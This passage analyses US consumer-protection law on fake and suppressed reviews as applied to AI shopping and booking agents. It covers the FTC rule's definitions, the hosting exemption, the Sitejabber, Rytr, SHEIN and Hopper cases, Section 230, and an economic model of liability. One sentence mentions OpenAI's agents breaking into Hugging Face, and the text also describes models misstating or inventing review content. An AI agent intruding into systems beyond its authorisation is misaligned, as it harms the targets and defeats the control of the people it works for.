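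Ordinary Reddit comments are not consumer reviews under the rule. In response to a question about Reddit, the FTC said that "free-floating consumer statements" fall outside the definition when they appear on a part of a site that is not for reviews. The definition therefore excludes much of what an agent finds through open web search. Forums, blogs and similar sites supplied about half of the top results in Luo and Chen's searches.

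A post outside the definition can still be unlawful. If an advertiser pays for a Reddit comment, the comment may become a testimonial, and section 465.2 forbids fake testimonials wherever they appear. Such payments are hard to detect. FTC staff treat the question-and-answer sections on product pages similarly. Answers from people with no incentive and no connection to the seller are not testimonials, so the rule doesn't cover them. Amazon's assistant reads these sections along with the reviews.

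In Buecheler and colleagues' test, the claim "chosen by over 10,000 customers" swayed GPT-4o. If a seller invents such a claim, Section 5 applies, but the Consumer Review Rule seems not to, because the claim is neither a review nor a count of followers.

### The hosting exemption

The rule defines "consumer review hosting" as providing the technical means for people to see or hear reviews that consumers have submitted to a site. Under section 465.2(d)(2), the bans on buying fake reviews and on getting them from insiders do not apply to reviews that appear because a business is "merely engaging" in hosting. Section 465.5 has a matching exemption for insiders' testimonials.

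A platform that only displays a stranger's review has not written or bought it, but the exemption still matters because the same text can be both a review and a testimonial. FTC staff say that a review is also a testimonial when a business gives an incentive for a review of its own product. Suppose a kettle maker gives out vouchers for reviews, and some false ones appear on the site of a retailer that sells the kettle. Without the exemption, the FTC could argue that the retailer was disseminating false testimonials about a product it sells and should have known they were false. The exemption protects the retailer as long as it only hosted them.

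The FTC settled on the definition while revising its draft rule. Most of its changes at that stage were clarifications and limits that took account of comments, and the commenters included review platforms and retailers' associations. A platform would understandably have wanted this limit, because if a court could ask what Tripadvisor should have known about each fake review it missed, its success at catching millions of others might count against it. Many hosts could also have invoked Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content, but the exemption means they don't need to.

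FTC staff say a host may ask customers for reviews and combine their ratings into an average without losing the protection. The rule does not require it to screen reviews or contact the people who wrote them. To retailers wondering whether to worry about fake reviews on their sites, the staff reply, "You should care about it, but you're not liable under the rule".

The average rating may be the most important part of that answer for an agent. If the manager's fake reviews raise the Lisbon hotel's average, the platform is still only hosting, even though it calculates and publishes the number that the agent reads.

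A business loses the protection when it selects reviews for its advertising. A retailer that copies a review from its product page into a marketing email is using it as a testimonial, and could be liable if it should have known that the review was fake. The retailer is not liable for leaving the review on the product page if it neither wrote nor bought it.

### What can still bind a platform

The exemption does not apply to section 465.2(a), so a platform may not write or sell fake reviews. A new hotel-booking site that filled its empty pages with reviews from invented guests would violate the rule, and the FTC would not have to show that the site should have known the reviews were fake. A site that buys reviews from a broker, rather than just hosting them, could also be liable if it should have known they were false and they concern its own business or something it sells.

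Section 465.7(b), which bans suppressing reviews, has no hosting exemption either. It applies when a business sells the products under review, hides reviews because they are negative, and represents or implies that the displayed reviews are most or all of those it received.

The Lisbon hotel's own website shows only positive reviews and leaves out the complaints about the nightclub. The heading "What our guests say", with an average rating on top, would probably imply that no reviews were missing. If the hotel labeled the same comments "Some of our favorite reviews", it would have a good defense under this section, although the selection could still mislead people in breach of Section 5. The hotel would still be responsible if it hired an outside company to filter out the complaints, according to the FTC's warning letter.

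Section 465.7(b) covers only businesses that sell the product, so a site that lists hotels but sells only advertising could hide the nightclub complaints without breaking it. The FTC could use Section 5 against such a site instead. A booking platform that takes the traveler's payment as merchant of record looks more like a seller, though it could argue that the hotel still sells the room. Section 465.7(b) clearly applies to the many products that Amazon sells itself.

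A platform may still withhold reviews that contain obscenity, private information or clearly false content, or that it reasonably believes are fake, as long as it applies the same criteria to positive and negative reviews. FTC staff say that sorting reviews is not suppression, so a retailer may by default show every five-star review first and every one-star review last without breaking the rule. Section 5 may apply, however, if customers then struggle to find the negative reviews. An agent that reads only the first screen of such a page would get a very favorable impression of the product.

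Together, these provisions mean that a retailer can be liable under the rule for hiding an honest complaint about a kettle, but not for leaving up praise that a stranger invented.

### What a business must have known

Two tests of knowledge apply to different facts at different stages of a case. The first, "knew or should have known", appears in several sections of the rule and is used to decide whether there was a violation. A business meets this test if it knew a review was fake or missed signs that should have made this clear. The FTC does not have to prove this under sections that don't use the phrase, such as the ban on writing fake reviews.

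To win a fine, the FTC has to meet a stricter test in section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act. It must show that the business knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that a rule prohibited it, so knowing that a review was fake is not enough. The statute also accepts knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which a court can infer from the facts.

Suppose the Lisbon manager pays a marketing agency to collect reviews, and five appear before any of the supposed guests has checked in. He should have known these were fake, so he has broken the rule. To fine him, the court would also have to find that he knew, or must have known in the circumstances, that he was breaking it. Without that finding, the FTC could still seek an order requiring him to stop and, under another part of the Act, refunds for customers.

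Some social media sites offer a built-in label for disclosing a commercial connection, but the FTC thinks that some of these labels are too small or too fleeting. A retail association proposed that businesses whose insiders used such a label should be safe from fines. When it adopted the rule, the FTC refused to promise this in every case and said that a fine would depend on whether the business met the test in section 5(m)(1)(A).

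FTC staff say that "should have known" does not create a general duty to investigate every review, but that a business may be liable if it ignores clear warning signs in reviews it has paid for. Their examples are reviews that appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, an unusually large number of reviews within a very short time, and reviews that mention the wrong product. For testimonials, a business should be suspicious if someone praises a product and then asks for a free one. For insider reviews, a manager at a small company who has asked staff to get reviews from their relatives should be suspicious of a reviewer who shares an employee's last name.

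A review platform can often spot such patterns more easily than the merchant can. Yet the warning signs create liability for the merchant that bought the reviews, not for a platform that merely displays them.

The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation when the FTC sent its warning letters in December 2025. If a court counted each of the manager's dozen reviews as a violation, his maximum fine would be about $637,000. The actual fine could be lower, because a court has to consider how much the business was to blame and what it can afford, among other things. The guest who couldn't sleep would not receive any of the fine, and the rule gives consumers no right to sue.

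### Enforcement so far

The FTC did not publicly enforce the rule in its first year. Mondaq's *Five Stars Zero Tolerance* describes the December 2025 warning letters as the agency's first public use of it. The FTC did pursue review fraud before then, including in a July 2025 case against NextMed, a telehealth company. According to the FTC's complaint, the review platform Trustpilot had removed many fake NextMed reviews and had told the company about the manipulation it detected. A merchant that has received such a notice would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to suspect its reviews.

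The NextMed case also involved conduct that the rule doesn't cover. DLA Piper (2025) identified three such practices: asking only satisfied customers for reviews, paying customers to remove or change honest negative reviews, and reporting negative reviews to a platform without a reasonable basis. Each can improve a rating without any fake reviews. In its Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies Section 5, the FTC warns businesses against actions that distort what consumers think of their products, but the Guides don't carry the rule's fines.

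On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name (BCLP, *Early Reviews Are In*, 2026). DLA Piper took the letters as a sign that the agency would look specifically for violations of this rule, instead of acting only on those it found during other investigations. The letter template includes a paragraph for "a multi-office practice group", so some recipients may have been medical or legal practices.

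Each letter gave the company five business days to describe what it would do. The FTC stressed that it had not formally found that anyone had broken the rule. It told recipients to stop any violations and, if necessary, to remove suspect reviews from their own sites and make their "best effort" to have them removed from others. If the Lisbon manager received a letter, he would have to ask Tripadvisor to delete the dozen reviews. The FTC was trying to get merchants to clean up the platforms' data, without ordering the platforms to do anything. A letter also makes it easier to win a fine later, because a company that has read a summary of the rule can hardly deny knowing what it prohibits.

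Actions followed against TruHeight in April 2026, Premium Home Service in May and Digital Forensics in October. On 24 November 2026, the FTC sued three companies in the SHEIN fast-fashion group in a federal court in California and announced a proposed $100 million settlement. SHEIN is both a retailer and a marketplace for other sellers, so the case is unusually relevant to platforms.

According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), the FTC alleged that SHEIN's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words. Lower-rated reviews with the same words allegedly went through extra screening, which delayed some and blocked others. SHEIN also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned their purchases, while presenting the published reviews as an accurate picture of buyers' opinions.

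If true, the screening by star rating is close to a clear violation of section 465.7(b), because SHEIN accepted the same words in a favorable review that it treated as suspect in an unfavorable one. Excluding people who returned items is harder to classify. SHEIN could argue that it applied this criterion to every review regardless of sentiment, which the rule allows. But people often return clothes because they are disappointed with them, so the exclusion would tend to remove complaints. The proposed order forbids SHEIN from doing either, whether or not the rule does.

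Neither Richards nor Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*, specifies whether the FTC brought its claim about reviews under the Consumer Review Rule or under Section 5. Either is possible, since the agency had challenged much the same conduct at Fashion Nova before the rule existed. The FTC has also combined such claims before. In 2023 it accused the shoe retailer Hey Dude of suppressing negative reviews in violation of Section 5 and of breaking a separate rule on late deliveries, according to ZwillGen's *FTC Pursues Retailer for Intentionally Suppressing Negative Consumer Reviews* (2023).

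SHEIN's $100 million settlement covered more than the allegation that it hid bad reviews. The complaint also covered late and missing orders, poor customer service, and claims about suppliers and the origin of cotton. A lawyer who spoke to Hooke said the case focused on customers whose orders arrived late or not at all. CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026) quoted the FTC's consumer protection director, who accused the company of misleading millions of people about its products, its suppliers and "the authenticity of its customer reviews". None of these accounts gives a separate figure for the reviews.

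A judge still had to approve the settlement when Hooke reported on it on 3 December, and SHEIN neither admitted nor denied the allegations. If approved, the order will require compliance reports for six years and let the FTC monitor the company for fifteen. The FTC can use the money for refunds or, if it finds them impractical, for other consumer relief. SHEIN had revenue of $41.9 billion in 2025, so the payment is slightly less than one day's revenue.

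## Can US law reach the firms that supply data to agents or run them?

US law can reach data suppliers and agent operators mainly for their own misleading claims. A firm that unknowingly passes on a stranger's fake review will rarely break the Consumer Review Rule. The most likely exception is a retailer whose own agent quotes reviews of goods the retailer sells. Section 5's general ban on deception covers more kinds of statement, but the FTC must still identify something misleading that the firm itself said, left out or supplied.

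### Four roles under the rule

The table assumes that the firm did not write the fake reviews or commission them.

| Role | Example | Liable under the rule for the fakes? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that licenses its reviews | Yelp's reviews in ChatGPT | Probably not | It creates fakes, or knowingly charges for them |
| Retailer that passes reviews on | A kettle shop that adds customers' reviews to its product feed | No | It bought the reviews or got them from insiders, and should have known they were fake |
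| Retailer whose own agent quotes reviews of goods it sells | Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | Possibly | Whether the quotation is advertising, and whether the retailer should have known it was false |
| Independent operator that recommends other firms' goods | ChatGPT recommending the Lisbon hotel | No | It sells the room itself, or invents the review |

### Is a licensed feed a sale of reviews?

A platform that licenses its reviews for a fee is the hardest case. Section 465.2(a) forbids a business to "write, create, or sell" a review that materially misrepresents the reviewer's existence or experience. It has no knowledge test, and the hosting exemption does not apply to it. If licensing reviews for a fee counts as selling them, Yelp would break the rule with every fake review it failed to remove from a paid feed, even if it had screened them carefully.

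One passage in the FTC's commentary on the rule supports this reading. A consumer organization objected that section 465.2(b) covered only businesses that deal in reviews of themselves or their own products, and so missed other firms that create or spread deceptive reviews. The FTC replied that those firms could be liable under section 465.2(a).

Other passages suggest the opposite. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked the FTC to confirm that the ban on disseminating testimonials would not cover "third parties that host or license reviews". The FTC answered that the ban could not cover them, because "disseminate" in section 465.2(b) applies only to testimonials. That answer concerns a different paragraph, so it doesn't settle what "sell" means in section 465.2(a).

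A second, broader answer comes from the FTC's response to a retailers' association. The association had complained that a retailer might be liable for sharing its reviews with a search platform even when the platform was not liable for displaying them. The FTC said that a retailer "or other entity" is liable for sharing reviews only if it would have been liable for displaying them on its own site. Yelp may display a stranger's fake review without liability, so by this logic it may share the review too. The FTC did not discuss whether being paid for the shared reviews changes this.

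The FTC's example of a seller is the review broker, whose customers pay for fakes, whereas an agent operator that licenses Yelp's reviews is paying for genuine ones. The FTC also refused to drop the "should have known" test from sections 465.2(b) and (c), reasoning that liability without it could be too harsh. It would be strange if the same rule held a careful platform strictly liable for a few fakes among millions of licensed reviews.

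Ordinary licensing is therefore probably not a sale of fake reviews. A court could disagree, but the FTC would have to argue against its own commentary. If the FTC sought a fine, the platform could cite that commentary as evidence that it had not knowingly broken the rule.

This reasoning protects only suppliers that license other people's reviews in good faith. A company that generated hotel reviews with a language model and licensed them to AI travel agents would be creating and selling fakes. A platform that kept charging for a batch it knew was fake would look much more like a broker.

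### Buying a feed and passing one on

Section 465.2(b) of the rule covers a purchased review only if it is about the buyer or something the buyer sells. That may exclude a firm that pays for a feed of reviews of other businesses. OpenAI, for example, doesn't sell the meals that Yelp's users review. On its face, a license fee does count as a purchase, because the rule defines purchasing a review as giving something of value in exchange for it.

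A shop that buys existing reviews of the kettles it sells is more exposed. The hosting exemption may not help, because it covers reviews that consumers submitted to the shop's own website, and these were submitted elsewhere. The shop could argue that the FTC meant payments to reviewers, since its examples of value include coupons and contest entries. It would also be liable only if it should have known that the reviews were fake. It would have reason to investigate if, for example, half of them described a different product.

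A firm is safer passing on reviews from its own customers. In their answers for businesses, FTC staff said that a company sharing its site's reviews with an outside review platform would be liable only for fakes that it had bought or had procured from insiders. A kettle shop that puts customers' reviews in its ChatGPT product feed is in much the same position.

The rule has a gap, however, for a merchant that sends an agent only the good reviews. Section 465.7(b), which bans hiding negative reviews, applies to reviews displayed in the part of a business's own website or platform that collects and shows them. Suppose the Lisbon hotel restores the eight complaints about the nightclub to its website but sends an agent operator only the forty favorable reviews. Because the feed is not part of the website, the ban seems not to apply, although the agent gets the same false impression as before.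 The FTC would have to use Section 5, under which its staff say unrepresentative reviews in marketing can be deceptive.

### When does a quoted review become advertising?

Suppose a shopper asks Amazon's assistant whether a kettle is quiet, and the assistant quotes a reviewer who wrote that she forgot the kettle was on but who never owned one. The hosting exemption applies if the assistant is only displaying her review. But if the quotation is a testimonial, Amazon is disseminating praise for something it sells, and section 465.2(b) makes it liable if it should have known that the praise was false.

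A testimonial is an advertising or promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects a customer's experience or opinion. The shopper will surely believe the quotation reflects one, so the dispute is over whether the quotation is promotional, as a review copied into a marketing email is.

A retailer could argue that its assistant only finds a relevant review, as a search box would, and that hosts may organize reviews without losing the exemption. The FTC could reply that the retailer's system chose one sentence out of thousands and put it in a sales conversation. The retailer's argument would be much stronger if the assistant quoted complaints as readily as praise than if the retailer had tuned it to raise sales and it mostly quoted praise, as a salesperson might.

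Amazon asked for a wider exemption during the rulemaking. Its proposed definition of hosting began with "includes but is not limited to" and listed organizing reviews and turning them into star ratings. The FTC rejected this wording, partly because it would have protected an unknown range of other activities, and adopted a narrower definition that covers only the technical means of displaying reviews. A word-for-word quotation fits that definition better than a paragraph written by a model does.

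A model-written summary of reviews might not count as a testimonial, because a sentence like "Customers find this kettle quiet" describes a group of reviews rather than one person's experience. It looks more like a factual claim by the retailer, and the FTC could challenge it under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Reviews that the kettle's maker rewarded with vouchers already count as testimonials before any agent finds them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) concludes that everyone involved in creating a false review of this kind may be liable. A retailer whose assistant finds the review a year later had no part in creating it, so the retailer would be liable only if quoting the review counts as dissemination and the retailer missed the warning signs.

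Marketplaces don't own much of what they list, but that may not be a strong defense under the FTC's rule on fake reviews. The draft rule referred to a business's "products or services", and a trade association asked whether this included everything in a department store, an online marketplace or a consignment business. The FTC changed the phrase to "the products or services it sells" and said the rule would apply to products sold by all three. A consignment business sells goods that belong to other people, so the rule doesn't seem to require the seller to own them.

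A store's agent could also break section 465.6, which bans companies from passing off a source they control as independent. The section covers a "website, organization, or entity", and a shopping assistant that ranks kettles could plausibly count as part of the retailer's website. FTC staff considered a company whose site ranks its own products against competitors'. If the site expressly claims to be independent, disclosing the owner does not cure the false claim. If it only implies independence, a prominent disclosure may be enough, depending on the overall impression. A retailer that advertises "unbiased" recommendations from its own assistant therefore risks breaking this section even if every review the assistant reads is genuine.

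### Why an independent operator falls outside

When ChatGPT recommends the Lisbon hotel, OpenAI isn't selling the room, so section 465.2(b) does not apply to the reviews behind the recommendation. The FTC aimed this part of the rule at marketers, and defended its knowledge test as balancing consumer protection against the burden on marketers that use reviews responsibly. A hotel has an obvious motive to exaggerate its merits and usually knows who its guests were, while an independent agent operator normally has neither the motive nor the guest list.

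The distinction weakens as agents take over more of the purchase. Google leaves the hotel or booking site as the merchant of record. With Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, it is less clear who the seller is. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the feature lets users buy an outside merchant's goods without leaving Amazon by sending that merchant their payment and shipping details. The outside merchant presumably makes the sale, but shoppers may think they bought from Amazon. An operator that charged customers in its own name and paid the merchant afterward would find it harder to argue that it sold nothing.

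An agent's own praise for a hotel is not a testimonial if nobody believes the agent has stayed there. FTC staff take a similar view of AI-generated avatars in advertising, which the rule does not generally ban. But if an agent invents a guest and quotes her, the quotation could be a testimonial from a person who doesn't exist. Section 465.2(a) applies to such testimonials whether or not the agent's operator sells the room.

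### Section 5 and the Sitejabber case

Section 5 applies regardless of who sells the product. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, summarized the test for deception in a 2024 dissent. The FTC must show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead consumers, but not that any particular consumer was deceived. Consumer Reports, the US consumer organization, pointed out during the rulemaking that the FTC doesn't have to prove knowledge or intent either.

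The FTC's case against Sitejabber shows how US law can reach a data supplier. Sitejabber collected reviews for online shops, published them on its own platform and supplied software widgets that displayed ratings on the shops' sites. It asked customers for ratings as soon as they had paid, before their orders had arrived. One question, "Why did you choose the [product] today?", came with a scale of one to five stars, and the stars customers gave then appeared as a rating of the product. Google and other search engines also displayed Sitejabber's inflated ratings and review counts, according to the FTC's announcement of November 2024.

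The customers were real and may have answered honestly, but Sitejabber had changed what their answers appeared to mean. An agent that received "4.8 stars, 2,000 reviews" from such a source could not have detected that none of the 2,000 people had used the product.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes two charges against Sitejabber, one for misrepresenting the ratings itself and one for giving the shops, through its widgets, the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive their customers. The second charge relies on a doctrine that makes a firm liable for supplying the tool or material that another firm uses to deceive. The FTC did not name Google as a defendant, although Google had shown the same inflated numbers.

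All five commissioners supported the case against Sitejabber. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that a company can be liable for supplying a product if any one of three conditions is met: the product has almost no lawful use, the supplier meant to help with a violation, or the supplier knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to violate Section 5. He thought Sitejabber met all three. He added that mixing ratings from before delivery with genuine ones made the entire star rating deceptive.

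The last point matters for agents that receive only an average rating. By the same reasoning, the dozen fake reviews from the Lisbon hotel's manager make its 4.4-star rating misleading as a whole. But Sitejabber designed the mixture and knew what was in it, whereas a review platform fooled by the manager did neither.

Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, put more weight on who had created the mismatch. She saw nothing inherently deceptive in collecting and displaying reviews "where the output accurately reflects the input". Sitejabber had built the mismatch into its widget, and nothing suggested that the shops could change what it displayed. With a licensed feed, responsibility may move to the firm that runs the agent. If Yelp supplies accurately labeled reviews and ChatGPT misdescribes them, the misleading design is OpenAI's.

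The FTC's order against Sitejabber became final in January 2025. It forbids the company from misrepresenting any rating or review it collects, moderates or displays, or helping others do so. The order required no payment, so a supplier that expects the same treatment risks little by misrepresenting reviews until it is caught. After that, the FTC warned, each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

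### Rytr and the limits of supplier liability

The case against Rytr, an AI writing service, began six weeks before the one against Sitejabber but ended differently. The FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive, and in December 2024 a divided commission banned it from offering any AI service for generating reviews. The FTC withdrew that order on 22 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. On the same day, it sent its ten warning letters to businesses about their reviews.

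The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI. It also rejected the original legal case, reasoning that Rytr's service was not inherently deceptive because it could produce an honest first draft of a review. Rytr's records showed that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

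This leaves a narrow but usable theory against data suppliers. Most licensed review feeds have an obvious lawful use, and a few undetected fakes don't change that. But if a platform's fraud team identifies the Lisbon manager's dozen reviews and deletes them from the website, while the platform leaves them in the feed it sells to agent operators, the platform has reason to know that the feed contains false reports about the hotel. Under the FTC's order, companies that supply deceptive marketing material to sellers can be liable. Selling the feed is similar, although an agent operator isn't the hotel's seller.

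The order also makes it hard to treat an agent as an illegal tool just because fake reviews can mislead it. Firms that use generative engine optimization to place false articles are easier targets, because a company that sells invented expert reviews of a client's boiler knows what the client will use them for.

### What an agent can say about the hotel

An operator's exposure under Section 5 depends heavily on how its agent words an answer. If the agent describes the Lisbon hotel as "top rated by real guests", it is making a claim about the reviewers as well as the hotel. If the operator has never checked whether the reviewers were guests, and the manager wrote a dozen of the reviews, the claim is false and the FTC could attribute it to the operator.

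"Several reviewers describe the rooms as quiet" is safer because it accurately reports what the page contains, even if some reviewers were lying. It could still mislead if the agent left out eight complaints about the nightclub. Section 5 fits Tripadvisor's "spotless" summary of a hotel whose reviews repeatedly mentioned food poisoning better than it fits a faithful summary of fake reviews, because Tripadvisor's summary didn't reflect the reviews.

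If the agent says "The rooms are quiet" without attributing this to reviewers, a user might take it as the operator's own assurance or as shorthand for what reviewers say. The FTC would have to persuade a court that reasonable users understood the statement as a factual claim and that it mattered to their choice.

A disclaimer may help a firm, depending on where it appears. OpenAI discloses on a help page that it does not verify the reviews ChatGPT summarizes. But the FTC said in its commentary on the review rule that a disclosure is not effective if consumers don't see it, and few people read a help page before asking ChatGPT for a hotel. Terms of service that put all responsibility on the user would not stop the FTC from acting, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce the most one-sided terms against users.

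The Future of Privacy Forum warns that an agent's operator may violate consumer protection or antitrust law if it requires merchants to pay for a listing or favors its own goods. An operator misleads users if it ranks a hotel first because the hotel paid and then calls it the best match, even if all the hotel's reviews are genuine.

### Hopper and a travel firm's own promises

The FTC's July 2026 settlement with Hopper, which runs travel-booking apps, confirms that a travel intermediary is responsible for its own promises. The FTC alleged that Hopper promised "no hidden fees" but charged them, and that it misrepresented total prices and the benefits of two paid services. For one of these, Price Freeze, customers paid a fee to hold a price. The FTC alleged that Hopper did not clearly disclose that the protection was capped and applied only if the booking was still available, and that it broke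 its promise to put the fee toward the booking.

Hopper agreed to pay $35 million for refunds and other redress. The complaint relied on Section 5 and, for short-term lodging booked since 12 May 2025, on a separate FTC rule about deceptive fees. The settlement includes no civil penalties, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

An agent that quotes $190 for a Lisbon room and adds a $25 service fee at checkout would face a similar complaint, at least if it served US customers. The Hopper case is weaker authority against an agent that repeats a hotel's outdated price, because the allegations concerned fees and services that Hopper controlled, not errors in a supplier's data. Hopper also stressed that the case did not involve its separate business serving other companies.

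### The FTC's position in 2026

Ferguson has since applied this view of company responsibility to AI agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that treats agents as people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for what they had caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the clearest statement yet from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson also said that it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it had.

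The remarks came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they fit that break-in better than a bad hotel recommendation. A shopping agent takes instructions from at least two parties. The user tells it to find a quiet room, and the operator decides which reviews the agent reads and how it ranks hotels. Ferguson's comparison rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between an operator and a supplier whose data was false.

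He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task and what limits applied. For a shopping agent, a useful log would also record which reviews it had read. Without that record, the FTC could not easily tell whether an operator had repeated a supplier's falsehood or added its own.

Another FTC proposal, a draft policy statement published on 1 July 2026, concerns what agents tell people. It addresses the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical account, summarizes the agency's theory that consumers expect the most accurate answers available because AI companies market their products as helpful. Under this theory, a developer that steers a model toward some other goal without clearly disclosing it is likely to deceive them. The immediate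 target was state regulation. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the FTC warned companies against altering outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and elsewhere.

The same theory would cover an operator that secretly favored hotels paying a higher commission, but not obviously one that looked for the best hotel and was misled by fake reviews, because that operator wasn't trying to steer users toward anything else. Screening out suspect reviews should also be safe, since its purpose is accuracy.

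Techdirt objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. It also argues that "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects, and cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a decision on platforms' choices about content. The First Amendment argument seems strongest for Techdirt's own example, a chatbot with a declared religious or political outlook. It is weaker for a secret commission on hotel bookings, where the FTC would be challenging a sales practice more than an opinion.

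### Does Section 230 protect an agent's summary?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Its exceptions include federal criminal law but not civil suits by the FTC. An operator accused of repeating a false review would probably cite Section 230 in its defense.

The argument for protection under Section 230 is that the guests supplied the information and the agent only selected and condensed it. During the rulemaking, the US Chamber of Commerce told the FTC that Section 230 "broadly immunizes" services that present third-party content. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Yelp was not responsible for a star rating that combined its users' ratings. An operator could argue that a written summary does the same thing in words. The court also protected Yelp when the reviews appeared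 on Google in essentially the same form, which helps any platform that supplies reviews to an agent.

The opposing argument starts from the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information. The operator's model, not anyone on Tripadvisor, wrote the agent's sentence and selected what to mention and how confidently to put it. Two models may summarize the same reviews differently, whereas anyone who calculates the average star rating will get the same number.

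Under an earlier appeals court decision, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. This suggests distinguishing falsehoods that an agent repeats from those its model introduces. An agent that accurately repeats the Lisbon manager's fake reviews calling the rooms quiet is passing on the manager's falsehood. The model introduces a new one when it turns repeated reports of illness into "spotless", or invents support for a product, as some models did in Luo and Chen's test.

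Under that approach, Section 230 protects operators more when the problem is bad data than when it is a bad model. An operator would therefore have good reason to improve its summaries but less reason to check whether the reviews were genuine.

A retailer's own agent has a weaker defense. The FTC told the Chamber of Commerce that a testimonial a business displays about something it sells is advertising, not third-party content under Section 230. If a customer review quoted by Amazon's assistant counts as a testimonial, the FTC would argue that the statute does not protect it. A court might disagree, because a customer wrote the words. Section 230 gives neither kind of operator a defense for its own claims, such as "real guests" or "no hidden fees".

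## When does liability give a firm a reason to clean its data?

A firm has a financial reason to clean its data when cleaning costs less than the losses it would avoid for itself. The losses of misled buyers don't count in that calculation unless the firm may have to pay for them. Liability adds a payment, weighted by the chance that the firm will have to make it. The firm therefore cleans if

C < n × (s + q × D),

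where C is the yearly cost of cleaning, n is the number of bad recommendations that cleaning prevents, s is the firm's own loss from each one, q is the chance that the firm has to pay for it, and D is the payment. Cleaning is worthwhile for society if C < n × h, where h is the buyer's loss. When s + q × D is less than h, some worthwhile cleaning won't happen.

The reasoning comes from the economics of accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets the goal of minimizing the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. A driver who must pay for all the harm she causes bears both costs, so the amount of care that minimizes her total cost is also best for society.

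### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented, except the maximum fine. An agent makes 1,000,000 recommendations a year, and 2% of them (20,000) rest on fake reviews. Each of these bad recommendations costs the buyer $40, so buyers lose $800,000 a year. For $300,000 a year, the operator could clean its data well enough to prevent 60% of the bad recommendations. Buyers would then avoid 12,000 losses worth $480,000, which is $180,000 more than the cleaning costs.

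The operator itself loses only $5 per bad recommendation, because a few disappointed users leave. Preventing 12,000 bad recommendations would save it $60,000, but cleaning the data would cost $300,000, so it doesn't clean. To break even, it would have to save $25 per bad recommendation, so liability would have to add $20 to its expected loss on each one. A 50% chance of paying for the buyer's $40 loss would be enough. So would a chance of about 1 in 2,650 of paying a fine of $53,088, the FTC's maximum for one violation.

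The operator in the example may lose even less than $5 on each bad recommendation. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, explain that a platform has reason to police its sellers if it expects buyers to return, but may not if they buy only once or would find it hard to leave. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that can make its ratings as accurate as it likes for free. The platform does best by always rating good sellers as good, but it has an incentive to be lenient with bad ones because it earns money from their sales too. If the operator earned an extra $6 commission on each bad recommendation, its $5 loss would become a $1 gain.

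A 50% chance that the operator pays is unrealistic if buyers have to sue for $40 each. Shavell points out that victims won't sue when a lawsuit costs more than the harm, even if the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented the harm cheaply. Many buyers also wouldn't know that a fake review had misled them. The usual answer is to raise the payment when few victims recover. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, give the example of doubling damages if only half of the victims sue. If only one misled buyer in 20 recovered money, that buyer would have to receive $400 to bring the operator's expected liability to $20 per bad recommendation, and $800 to bring it to the full $40 harm.

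Another obstacle can be that harm is hard to estimate in advance and to trace to the platform. For these reasons, *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), an analysis of social media regulation, argues that making platforms pay for all harm from disinformation would probably not work. The harm from a disappointing hotel room is easier to value than the harm from political disinformation, but tracing the booking to a fake review may be just as hard.

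### Paying for every loss or only for carelessness

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L (B < PL). In the example, cleaning costs $300,000 and reduces the expected loss by $480,000, so an operator that didn't clean would be negligent.

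Cleaning can become worthwhile at a lower expected payment per bad recommendation under negligence than under strict liability. After cleaning, the operator still makes 8,000 bad recommendations. It would pay for these under strict liability but not under negligence, because it took the required care. Under negligence, cleaning therefore removes its liability for all 20,000 bad recommendations, so an expected payment of $12 for each is enough. That is a 30% chance of paying $40, compared with the 50% chance needed under strict liability. The difference disappears if a court charges a careless operator only for the extra losses its carelessness caused. Cleaning then removes liability for only the 12,000 preventable recommendations, and the required expected payment is $20 again.

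Under a negligence rule, however, the court has to work out how much cleaning is worthwhile and how much the firm did, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm and who caused it. Shavell warns that if courts often make mistakes about care, firms may take too much of it to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

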